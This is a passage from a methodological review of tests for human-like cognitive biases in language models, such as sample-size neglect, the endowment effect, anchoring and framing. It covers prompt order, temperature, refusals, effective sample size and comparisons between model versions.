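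In 800 sessions, both models copied the people they had read about, and the size of the experiment made no significant difference. After reading about wary people, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.26 times as heavily as gains when the experiment was large and 1.22 times when it was small. After reading about keen gamblers, it weighed losses 1.07 times as heavily as gains for both sizes. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied behaviour without drawing the statistical inference.

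That conclusion is plausible, but 43 people are more informative than the design assumes. About 40 percent of the wary people accepted the bet to win $6 or lose $5, compared with about 80 percent of the keen ones. With 43 people in each group, that 40-point gap is about four standard deviations, so even a careful statistician would believe it. A sample of five would make a sharper test. The models also had to state their own preferences, which need not follow other people's choices, whatever the sample size.

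Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used a belief question with a calculable answer. They showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After each toss, the models had to predict the next one, and the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to "heads". If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after *k* heads in *n* tosses the correct probability of heads on the next toss is

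(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent as the evidence grew. The larger ones distinguished better between coins with different biases, but often moved too far towards 0 or 100 percent. Smaller models could give visibly different results depending on whether the tosses arrived one at a time or all in one prompt.

The overshooting may come partly from the question's wording. Someone who is sure that a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time should always predict "heads" for the next toss. A model that does this will put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if its estimate of the coin's bias is correct. Asking for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses avoids this problem.

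Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, ask mainly for that number, and their study comes closest to a full series. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence from 8, 16, 32 or 64 tosses, then a further batch. How far the estimate moves after the new tosses shows how much the model relies on the old ones.

If half of the old tosses were heads, the estimate is 50 percent whether there were 8 tosses or 64. After 16 new tosses with 12 heads, the estimate should rise, by the formula above, to 17/26, or 65 percent, if there were 8 old tosses, but only to 45/82, or 55 percent, if there were 64. A model that ignores sample size will raise its estimate by the same amount in both cases.

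Li and colleagues turn this into a number by varying the share of heads in both the old and the new tosses. If the estimate changes by *a* for each unit of change in the old share, and by *S* for each unit of change in the new share, then

weight of the old evidence = number of new tosses × a / S

This weight equals the number of old tosses if the calculation is correct, but the models' weights often differed from that number. When the prompt listed 64 old tosses one by one, they counted as 20 to 53, depending on the model. When it gave only the totals, they counted as anything from 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary counted as a few dozen listed tosses whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. This is sample-size neglect, and recalling a textbook answer could not mask it.

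The models did much better when they reasoned in writing and stated the counts first. Their estimates then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the prompt had listed or summarised them. The estimates followed the written count even when that count was wrong.

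## Running the test and counting the answers

A tester with good prompts still has to decide how to send them to the model and how much evidence the answers provide. It is easy to overestimate the evidence, because a thousand answers from one model can provide as little information as 25 independent ones.

### One conversation or several

Most of these tests need at least two answers from the same model, such as a selling price and a buying price. These should normally come from separate calls, as in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, so that one can't influence the other. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) suggests "stateless" calls, which carry nothing over from earlier ones.

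Bini and colleagues instead put related scenarios into a single call, because some of the original experiments asked each person both questions. Their prompt tells the model to treat each scenario as completely separate, but the first answer is still in the model's context when it generates the second. Agreement between the two answers is therefore weak evidence that they would also agree across two separate conversations.

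Putting both questions in one prompt doesn't save money either. Helm and Priebe (2026) point out in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* that the tester then has to run both orders, which doubles the number of calls. Separate answers can also be reused, so one set of selling prices can be compared with both buying prices and choosers' prices.

### The order of the options

Models often favour an option because of its place in the list. *QSTN* (2025) reports that all nine models in an earlier study favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale in half its samples, and a small model's average answer moved by about 0.20 on a normalised scale. That would be 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent of market value.

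Some newer models are less affected by the order of the answers, but not all. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models yield to a user's opinion, found that most order effects were small. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which leaned towards the last-listed answer by 23.3 percentage points in yes-or-no questions and towards the first-listed one by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly. A tester therefore can't measure the bias in one format and subtract it from results in another.

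Models respond to an option's label as well as its position. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which 43 models favoured the label "A" even when the order of the options was random. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) told GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 that the order and labels were random, but both biases remained.

The usual remedy is to use every order of the options equally often, which means six orders for the three options in the hospital problem. This averages the bias out without removing it. A model that always picks the first option scores 100 percent if the smaller hospital always comes first, and 33 percent over all six orders. The tester should therefore also report the score for each position of the correct answer. Asking the model to write "the smaller hospital" instead of a letter avoids the label problem.

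### Temperature

A low temperature makes answers more uniform, which can look like certainty. A model that chooses the smaller hospital in 55 of 100 runs at temperature 1 will choose it almost every time at temperature 0.

A second setting, top-p, can hide even more. It keeps only the most likely words, just enough to reach a given total probability, and the software draws from those. Bini and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9. If a model initially gives the smaller hospital 80 percent and the larger one 20 percent, this temperature changes the split to 94 and 6. If the software applies the temperature first, top-p then removes the larger hospital, and the model chooses the smaller one in every run. Some of the unanimous results in their study may therefore be partly due to these settings.

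Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For example, if a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, temperature 0 turns every chance above 50 percent into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. This raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Random variation between runs has become variation between questions, which more runs can't reduce.

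Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure made accuracy at that setting vary, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

The exact temperature may matter less than the prompt. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests models as judges of other models' work, one judge's score varied by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0. Changing the structure of the prompt moved the score by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model, though the effect differed for another. It is usually sensible to use the default temperature, or 1 to see the model's own spread of answers.

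### Written reasoning and answer format

The tester can ask the model for only its choice or let it reason first. If the developer reveals the model's word probabilities, a tester who asks for only the choice can see directly that, for example, "smaller" has a probability of 80 percent and "larger" 20 percent. This is more precise than counting 100 sampled answers. But *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites research showing that a model's most probable first word often doesn't match the answer it gives when it can write freely.

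A model may therefore give one answer when it chooses immediately and another when it reasons first. Messing recommends treating the reasoning mode and the output format as separate factors in the design, because changing them may change what the test measures. If resources allow, a tester should run the hospital problem both ways and report the two scores separately.

Fixed formats such as JSON make answers easy to count, but they can also affect what the model answers. Messing cites earlier work in which formatting choices alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. A program may also misread a reply if the model writes "The smaller hospital" without the required brackets, but this formatting mistake isn't evidence of how well the model understands sample size. When a model reasons freely, whoever extracts its final choice may pick up an option that it considered and rejected. It is worth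 saving every full reply and checking a sample by hand.

Using a second model to score the reasons adds another source of error. When Messing compared three models that judged whether answers were safe, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the estimated score. For a test with a few hundred replies, having two people score them may be simpler.

### Refusals

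Leaving refusals out can change the result. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 hospital prompts and gets 60 right. It scores 67 percent if only the answers are counted, but 60 percent if all the prompts are. If it had answered the other ten, it could have scored from 60 to 70 percent. Reporting this range is better than choosing one of the figures without saying so, and it matters most for a model that refuses often, as Llama 2 70B did in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's test.

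In a valuation test, refusals can also make the average buying and selling prices incomparable. If a model gives a buying price for 100 items but a selling price for only 70, the two averages cover different sets of items. The tester should compare prices only for the 70 items that have both, and report which items are missing.

Repeating a prompt until the model answers has a similar problem, because it replaces a refusal with whatever the model says when it happens not to refuse. Demanding an answer in the prompt is more transparent. Bini and colleagues did this for questions with price charts, telling the models always to give a concrete number. The demand then becomes part of the question, so every version has to include it. Their analysis of preference questions has 7,150 answers, but asking 12 models six questions 100 times each should give 7,200. The 50 missing answers could hardly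 change the overall result, but they would matter if they all belonged to one model and one question.

### The model's version and the date

A product name isn't enough to identify a model. ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard both changed their answer to the hospital problem between March and August 2023 while keeping the same names. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version, one that the developer doesn't keep updating. Helm and Priebe give the full identifier of each hosted Mistral model, such as "ministral-8b-2512", and state that they turned off thinking mode in the Qwen models.

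A report should therefore include the model's identifier, the dates of the calls, the temperature and top-p, the thinking mode, and the full text of every prompt, including any system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the question). A developer may still withdraw a hosted model, so others can repeat a test years later only if the model is open.

### What a hundred calls measure

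Running one prompt a hundred times measures how one model answers one wording. The answers differ only because the model samples words at random, so they are not equivalent to answers from a hundred participants.

Suppose all 100 answers are correct. The true error rate for that prompt could still be above zero, since a model that errs 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 runs without a mistake. To find an upper limit, we can ask which error rate *e* would produce a perfect result only 5 percent of the time:

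(1 − e)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3 percent

We can therefore be fairly confident that, at these settings, the model errs on this wording less than about 3 percent of the time. This limit does not apply to other wordings, because the calls did not test how the model reacts to a change in the text.

The usual formula for a margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails here because it gives zero when *p* is 100 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it also gives intervals that are too narrow in less extreme cases. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time.

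In the coin experiment, ChatGPT kept the older coin in 37 of 40 runs. The usual formula for a 95 percent interval gives 92.5 percent plus or minus 8.2 points, which puts the upper end above 100 percent. An exact interval avoids this. Its lower end is the true rate at which ChatGPT would keep the older coin in 37 or more of 40 runs only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would do so in 37 or fewer runs only 2.5 percent of the time. This gives 79.6 to 98.4 percent. For the 34 of 40 people who kept the older coin, the same method gives 70.2 to 94.3 percent.

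Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because exact intervals tend to be slightly too wide. For 37 of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 80.1 to 97.4 percent, close enough to the exact interval that the choice hardly matters. Both intervals describe only the uncertainty from repeating the same prompt.

Whether that is enough depends on what the tester wants to know. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Someone who will use one fixed prompt in a product may need only benchmark accuracy, but a claim that a model neglects sample size is about generalized accuracy.

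### How much a thousand calls are worth

To learn about the wider set, the tester has to use several wordings and allow for the similarity between answers to the same one. Suppose each wording gets *m* calls, every answer has variance *v*, and any two answers to the same wording have correlation *r*. The sum of the *m* answers then has *m* variances of *v* and m(m − 1) covariances of *rv*, which add up to

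mv × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Without the correlation, the variance would be just *mv*. The correlation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, and *n* answers in total are worth only

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 20 wordings, 50 calls each and a correlation of 0.8 between answers to the same wording, the effective sample size is 1,000/40.2, or about 25. If 60 percent of the answers are correct, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with 3 points if we wrongly treat all the answers as independent.

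A correlation of 0.8 may sound extreme, but it arises if a model is right 95 percent of the time on half of the wordings and 5 percent of the time on the other half. More calls per wording then add almost nothing:

| Wordings | Calls per wording | Total calls | Effective number at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 24 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 122 |
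| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 238 |

Qiu (2026) tested the formula on real evaluations in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One evaluation used school mathematics problems made from templates, with a correlation of about 0.74 between problems from the same template. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.65 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.24 points when they all came from ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. The simple formula underestimated the increase by 13 to 21 percent, mainly because it does not account for the limited supply of templates.

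The correlation can also be small. In Qiu's study, it was typically only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. Messing found that four wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent. So the tester should estimate *r* in a pilot run, for instance with 20 wordings and ten calls each, before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget.

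#### False differences between wordings

Helm and Priebe show what happens when a test ignores this correlation. They had ten models play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes, and asked whether each shopper would be interested in a product. They wrote 50 paraphrases of a customer's request for sneakers and compared one half with the other. Both halves were about sneakers, so there was no real difference between them.

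A standard test should give a false positive about 5 percent of the time. With 50 simulated shoppers, the sign test, which counts how many shoppers lean each way, gave one 31 to 72 percent of the time in nine of the ten models. The tenth model always answered "yes". A paraphrase that makes one simulated shopper keener tends to make the others keener too, so 50 characters played by one model are not 50 independent participants.

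Their alternative treats the wording as the unit of analysis. For the endowment effect, the tester would first calculate the average gap between selling and buying prices for each pair of wordings. The tester would then flip the signs of these gaps at random many times and count how often the overall average is at least as far from zero as the real one. If that rarely happens, chance differences between wordings are a poor explanation for the result. In the sneaker comparison, this method kept the false alarm rate close to 5 percent.

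The method needs at least six pairs of wordings to reach the usual 5 percent threshold. Five pairs give 32 possible patterns of signs. Even if all five gaps point the same way, two of those patterns are as extreme as the real one, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25 percent. With six pairs it is 2/64, or 3.1 percent.

More wordings also make it easier to detect a real difference. When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots, they detected a difference in Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model every time with 20 wordings and five calls for each. They detected it about half the time when they made the same number of calls with only five wordings. But adding wordings cannot reveal a problem that all of them share, such as the words "minimum" and "maximum" in every pair of price questions.

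When comparing two models, the tester should give both the same wordings and analyse the difference between their scores on each wording, as Miller recommends. Some wordings are harder for every model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's removes that shared difficulty. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

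### Six or ten questions

The same reasoning applies to studies that use several questions. Bini and colleagues collected 12,000 answers to only ten belief questions. GPT-4 gave the same type of answer in all 100 runs on nine of the ten, so its 1,000 answers provide little more information than ten would. The researchers therefore clustered their standard errors by question, which allows answers to the same question to be correlated and takes most of the information from differences between questions.

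That is the right approach, but clustering works poorly with so few questions. The calculation uses only six or ten questions to estimate how much questions differ, so it tends to underestimate the uncertainty. With ten templates in Qiu's mathematics test, resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustering, produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true score only 85 percent of the time.

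A rough correction for having few questions is to require a larger effect relative to its standard error. With many questions, an effect must be 1.96 times its standard error to be significant at the 5 percent level. With ten questions it must be about 2.26 times, and with six about 2.57 times. Bini and colleagues found that newer models were 23 percentage points less likely than older ones to answer preference questions rationally, with a standard error of 11.6 points. The ratio is 1.99, which passes the usual threshold but not the one for six questions. On belief questions, newer models were 41 points more likely to answer rationally, with a standard error of 12.5 points, and the ratio of 3.3 passes both thresholds.

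Researchers studying sample-size neglect can therefore make the same error themselves. Bini and colleagues also test each question separately, and 100 identical answers to a question give a p-value that rounds to zero. This is strong evidence about that prompt, but a reader who takes it as evidence about sample-size problems in general is looking at the percentage and overlooking how few problems it rests on. Research on methods has the same weakness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts for models that judge answers, and found that both prompts led to the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions for one judge and seven of ten for the other. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for eight matches out of ten runs from 44 to 97 percent.

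### A checklist for published tests

- Does the report give the exact model version, the dates, the settings and the full prompts?
- Did related questions go in separate conversations? If they shared one, did the researchers try both orders?
- Did the order and labels of the options vary, and are there separate results for each order?
- Could the model reason in writing before it chose?
- How many replies were refusals or unreadable, and would the conclusion hold if they had all gone the other way?
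- How many different questions and wordings were there, apart from the number of calls?
- Do the margins of error treat the question or wording as the unit, and are there enough of them for that to work?
- If a score is 0 or 100 percent, does it still have a margin of error?

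## How results differ between errors and between model versions

Most studies of the endowment effect or sample-size neglect in language models also cover framing, anchoring and other errors, and some compare older models with newer ones. Newer models have generally done better on questions whose answer can be calculated, but the results for questions of preference are mixed.

### Related errors

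Tversky and Kahneman attributed sample-size neglect, base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy to a habit of judging by resemblance. Economists attribute the endowment effect, along with several other errors about value, to loss aversion.

| Error | What it is | Usual kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | Judging a particular case without regard to how common such cases are | Belief |
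| Conjunction fallacy | Rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone, as in the Linda problem | Belief |
| Anchoring | Letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it | Belief |
| Framing | Answering differently when the same facts come in different words, such as losses instead of gains | Preference |
| Loss aversion | Giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size | Preference |
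| Money illusion | Judging sums of money by their face value instead of by what they can buy | Either |

Tests for anchoring and framing, like valuation tests, use two prompts that differ in a detail that shouldn't matter. Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT to think of a random number, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200, and then estimate how many books a bartender in Memphis owns. Its estimates averaged 20.8 after the lower range and 106 after the higher one, compared with 22.5 and 80.5 for people. ChatGPT also rated a medicine 5 out of 7 in all 11 runs when told that 70 in 100 patients improved, and 4 in all 11 runs when told that 30 in 100 did not. People's ratings averaged 5.2 and 4.6.

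### Thirty errors in twenty models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tests for the endowment effect and 29 other biases. Malberg and colleagues chose the 30 from a list of 188 known biases, mostly taking those that management research mentions most often. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts for each bias, or 30,000 tests in all. In the anchoring test, for example, one prompt asks a manager what percentage of a budget to allocate to some purpose. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87 percent.

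Most of the 30 errors appeared in the same direction as in humans. On a scale from −1 to 1, framing averaged 0.41 over the 20 models and anchoring averaged 0.39. Framing was positive in every model and anchoring in all but one. Loss aversion averaged 0.33 but varied widely, from about zero in Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.73 in WizardLM-2 8x22B. The endowment effect averaged −0.05 and was one of the few errors with no clear direction.

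Two errors, status quo bias and the disposition effect, were strongly reversed on average. The disposition effect is investors' habit of selling assets that have gained value and keeping those that have lost it. In both tests, a negative score means that the model tended to choose change. In an exchange test, this tendency could cancel out an effect of ownership, because the model may trade away whichever item it was given, the mug or the chocolate.

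Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how biased it was. They measured capability using Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and bias by averaging the absolute values of a model's scores. The 20 models' averages ranged from 0.32 to 0.41, while the program that picked options at random scored 0.54. That program had no bias in either direction, so the measure must also reflect inconsistency. A model with a consistent human-like bias could score the same as one with erratic answers. I would therefore not conclude from this comparison that human-like errors are as common in strong models as in weak ones.

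### Newer and larger models

Bini and colleagues designed their study to compare models within a family. They took three models from each of four families: a large recent one, a smaller recent one and an older one. For Gemini, for instance, these were 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.0 Pro. The differences in how often the models gave the keyed answer were:

| Comparison | Ten belief questions | Six preference questions |
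|---|---|---|
| Large recent models compared with older ones | 41 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Large recent models compared with smaller recent ones | 24 points more often | 33 points less often |

The two differences by model size have standard errors of about 9 points, so both are significant even with so few questions. The 23-point difference between generations is not significant. The evidence for the preference result is therefore stronger for size than for generation.

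When models gave fewer keyed answers, they didn't always give more human-like ones. The share of human-like answers to preference questions was 27 percentage points higher in the newer models and 22 points higher in the larger ones, but neither difference is significant by the stricter standard for six questions. Some of the change was toward answers that were neither rational nor typical of people.

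The Gemini family shows the belief trend most clearly. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the keyed answer most of the time on each of the ten belief questions, including the three about sample size. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five and Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. The Claude family shows the preference trend. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one.

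Even among the four large models, success on one belief question did little to predict success on another. All four avoided the conjunction fallacy in every run. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B also took base rates into account every time, but Claude 3 Opus never gave the answer scored as correct on that question. In the anchoring test, the irrelevant number had no effect on GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it swayed Claude 3 Opus in 57 percent of runs and Llama 3 70B in every run.

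#### What counts as a rational preference

The preference trend depends on what the researchers score as rational, which was an answer that fits expected utility theory. One question has two scenarios:

- You have received $1,000. Choose between another $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of another $1,000.
- You have received $2,000. Choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000.

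In both scenarios, the certain option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same choices in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B always took the certain option in both scenarios, which is the answer scored as correct.

But the gamble also pays $1,500 on average. Someone who cares only about the average payout has no reason to prefer either option, so they can choose differently in the two scenarios without contradiction. Someone who enjoys risk would take the gamble both times, which is also consistent, yet Bini and colleagues put that pattern in the "other" category. Random tie-breaking would not give the same pattern 100 times, so the three models' answers do show that the description influenced the choice, but not that the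 models made a costly mistake.

#### Forecasts from charts

Bini and colleagues also tested six of the models, all recent ones, on forecasting. Each model saw a chart of 40 values, in which every value was a fixed share of the previous one plus or minus a random amount. If the share is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 20 for the next value and 50 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.5, for the value five steps ahead. People tend to overestimate the share, so they expect high values to stay high for too long.

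The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made the same error. The larger models forecast the next value about correctly, which fits the trend on belief questions, but they also overestimated the share when forecasting five steps ahead. Their advantage on these questions therefore doesn't extend to every version of a task.

#### Two untested explanations

Bini and colleagues offer a conjecture for each trend but did not test either one. Preferences may become more human-like because developers increasingly rely on training with human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. Beliefs may become more accurate because larger models, with more training data and computing power, are better at finding statistical regularities.

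All 12 models had some training on human feedback, so the first explanation works only if the amount or kind of that training differed between them in a way that matches the results. The study didn't measure this. *Sparks of Rationality*, by Tak and colleagues, attributes its models' reversed endowment effect to similar training, so the same cause would have to explain both a human-like result and its opposite.

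The second conjecture is more plausible, but a simple alternative is that newer models have seen more copies of these particular problems with their solutions. Parallel forms of the problems could help to separate the two explanations, but the study used questions close to the originals.

### One model with opposite results

Malberg and colleagues found no link between capability and bias, while Bini and colleagues found two strong trends in opposite directions. These results can both be true, because opposite trends can cancel out in an average. If better models score 0.2 lower on 15 errors of belief and 0.2 higher on 15 errors of preference, their average over all 30 doesn't change. The two large studies also made different comparisons, since Malberg and colleagues compared models from many developers and Bini and colleagues compared related models.

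There is a sharper disagreement about individual errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro took part in both studies:

| Error | Average score in Malberg and colleagues' study | Human-like answers in Bini and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.41 | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0.01 | 88% |
| Hyperbolic discounting (being impatient about short delays but not about distant ones) | 0.15 | 100% |

The two studies support opposite conclusions about anchoring and loss aversion in the same model. Their settings differed somewhat, but their questions differed much more. Bini and colleagues took their anchoring question from Tversky and Kahneman, who asked people for percentages such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. A model may have learned that figure in training, in which case an anchor has little effect. The other study asked for a budget share in an invented business situation, which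 has no true value to recall. A number in the prompt is then one of the few things a model can use, and a manager's question about "more than 87 percent" may even be a reasonable hint.

These results are therefore about particular families of questions, and labels such as "anchoring" and "framing" each cover several. For framing, Suri and colleagues' medicine question changes how a single fact sounds, while the $1,500 question changes whether a gamble looks like a gain or a loss. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tested seven models with five questions per error, found anchoring in the human direction, with an average of 0.16, but framing was reliably reversed, at −0.34. Loss aversion leaned the reverse way in all seven models, but its size varied too much across the five questions for a firm conclusion.

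### Models that reason first

Thinking mode seems to push models' preferences away from the human pattern. Tak and colleagues tested whether models' choices obey four axioms, or basic rules, that together define a rational chooser in expected utility theory:

- **Completeness:** the model can compare any two options. The researchers asked each question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model that changed its answer or declared the options incomparable failed.
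- **Transitivity:** a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** the model switches once as the odds improve. It chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10, while the chance of the $30 rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points.
- **Independence:** adding the same extra possibility to both options doesn't change the choice. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67 percent chance of $30 to a 67 percent chance of $20, if both gambles otherwise pay $10.

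Models of different families and sizes complied more often with thinking switched on. In further tests with thinking on, the smaller Qwen3 mostly chose whichever option paid more on average and showed little sign of loss aversion.

Part of this improvement may come from better arithmetic. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so each question had a right answer that the model could calculate. This makes these tests closer to belief questions. The completeness and transitivity tests often did not specify a goal, so they are better evidence that thinking makes a model's own choices more consistent.

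With thinking on, the same Qwen3 model chose consistently but still set selling prices below buying prices. It also almost always avoided gambles with unknown odds and demanded less compensation for longer waits than for shorter ones. None of this necessarily breaks the four axioms, which require consistent choices but allow the model to treat a mug it owns differently from other mugs.

According to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 20 models found that conversational models were sensitive to framing while reasoning models were not. The evidence on anchoring is more mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, and a third in which stronger GPT models kept following the anchor even when the prompt told them to reason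 step by step or to ignore it.

The trend Bini and colleagues found, in which more advanced models gave fewer rational answers to preference questions, may therefore have been specific to its time. Their 12 models came out between 2022 and 2024, before thinking modes were common, and the prompt made each model choose before it explained. If thinking pushes models towards the highest average payout, later generations could well show the reverse.

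### An error that vanished between versions

The best-documented case of an error disappearing is in Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski's *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022). They wrote 150 new versions of three well-known puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. It is tempting to answer that the camera costs 40 cents, but it costs 20 cents. They gave the puzzles to a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to about 450 people.

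The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer. Most of their replies made no sense or were wrong in some other way. The tempting answer became more common as the models grew, and the most advanced version of GPT-3 gave it 80 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people. The rate then fell to 15 percent in ChatGPT-3.5 and zero in ChatGPT-4. A model apparently has to understand a puzzle fairly well before it can make the human-like error. Very weak and very strong models can therefore both have a low rate of such errors, which is another reason to count the other wrong answers separately.

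The new models also answered in a new way. GPT-3 replied with a short phrase, while ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning in 97 percent of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in about 85 percent, although nobody had asked them to. To see how much this mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra and told the ChatGPT models to give only the shortest possible answer. The shares of correct answers were:

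| Model | Short answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (most advanced version) | 5% | 28% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 88% | 95% |

Written reasoning helped both models, but the gap between them was 83 points without it, so most of the improvement between versions must have come from some other change.

Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by giving that version of GPT-3 further training for chat. Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about other causes, such as better training on human feedback or exposure to more puzzles of this kind. On one type of puzzle, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2 to 92 percent when the prompt included two solved examples. That type is easy to imitate, since the answer is a number already in the question, but the result shows that very little exposure can remove an error. The puzzles' new wording ruled out word-for-word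 recall, but the newer models could still have learned from similar puzzles.

### What else changes between versions

Two versions of a model usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can show that an error became less common but rarely shows why.

Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. The training text of newer models may also include the research on older ones, with the test questions and answer keys. Malberg and colleagues published all 30,000 of their tests and asked people not to train models on them, but they cannot enforce this.

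In three of Bini and colleagues' four model families, the newer large model was also five to ten times as big as the older one, according to mostly unofficial estimates. Only the Llama comparison keeps the size the same, at 70 billion parameters. In the GPT family, the models compared by size also differ in age. GPT-4o counts as the smaller version of GPT-4, but it came out a year later and did slightly better on the MMLU exam, and its developers don't disclose its size. The cleanest comparison by size is between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, which have similar designs and training data.

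Developers can change a model without changing its name, so two studies of "GPT-3.5" from different months may have tested different models. An update to the older model partway through the research can also cause an apparent difference between versions.

If the new version reasons before it answers by default and the old one doesn't, comparing them mixes the effect of the version with the effect of the setting. A tester can separate the two effects by running both versions with and without written reasoning, as in Hagendorff and colleagues' table. Some recent models may not let the tester turn reasoning off completely, but the tester can still compare several levels of it.

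A fair comparison also tests both versions on the same prompts in the same week, and includes parallel forms of each problem to check that any improvement extends beyond the well-known wording.

### Results from models of late 2025

Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used 12 scenarios from a 1997 survey by Shafir, Diamond and Tversky, with their original wording. Each model answered each scenario ten times through its free chat website, in a new conversation each time.

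In one scenario, Ann gets a raise of 2 percent in a year without inflation, and Barbara gets 5 percent in a year with 4 percent inflation. Ann's pay therefore buys about 2 percent more than before and Barbara's only about 1 percent more. In another, three people sell their houses after a year of falling, stable or rising prices. Some of the results were:

| Question | Answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
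| Who is doing better in economic terms? | Ann | 98% | 71% |
| Who is happier? | Barbara | 53% | 64% |
| Who is more likely to leave for another job? | Barbara | 82% | 35% |
| Who made the best house deal? | The seller with the best result after inflation | 98% | 37% |
| Who made the better deal selling books? | The seller with the higher profit at face value | 77% | 87% |

The models nearly always adjusted for inflation when the question was plainly economic, but the book question was an exception. Tom's shop bought books for $20 a copy and sold them for $44. Joe's shop bought them a year later for $22, after 10 percent inflation, and sold them for $45. If both sales happen at the same time, Tom's $20 is worth $22 in today's money, so his real profit is $22, less than Joe's $23. Most of the models' answers still favoured Tom, whose profit before adjusting for inflation was $24.

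The question about happiness asks how someone else feels, so the answers are doubtful evidence for Ciganovic and colleagues' interpretation that the model shows some money illusion. If people enjoy a 5 percent raise more than a 2 percent one, "Barbara" is a good prediction whether or not the model shows the illusion itself.

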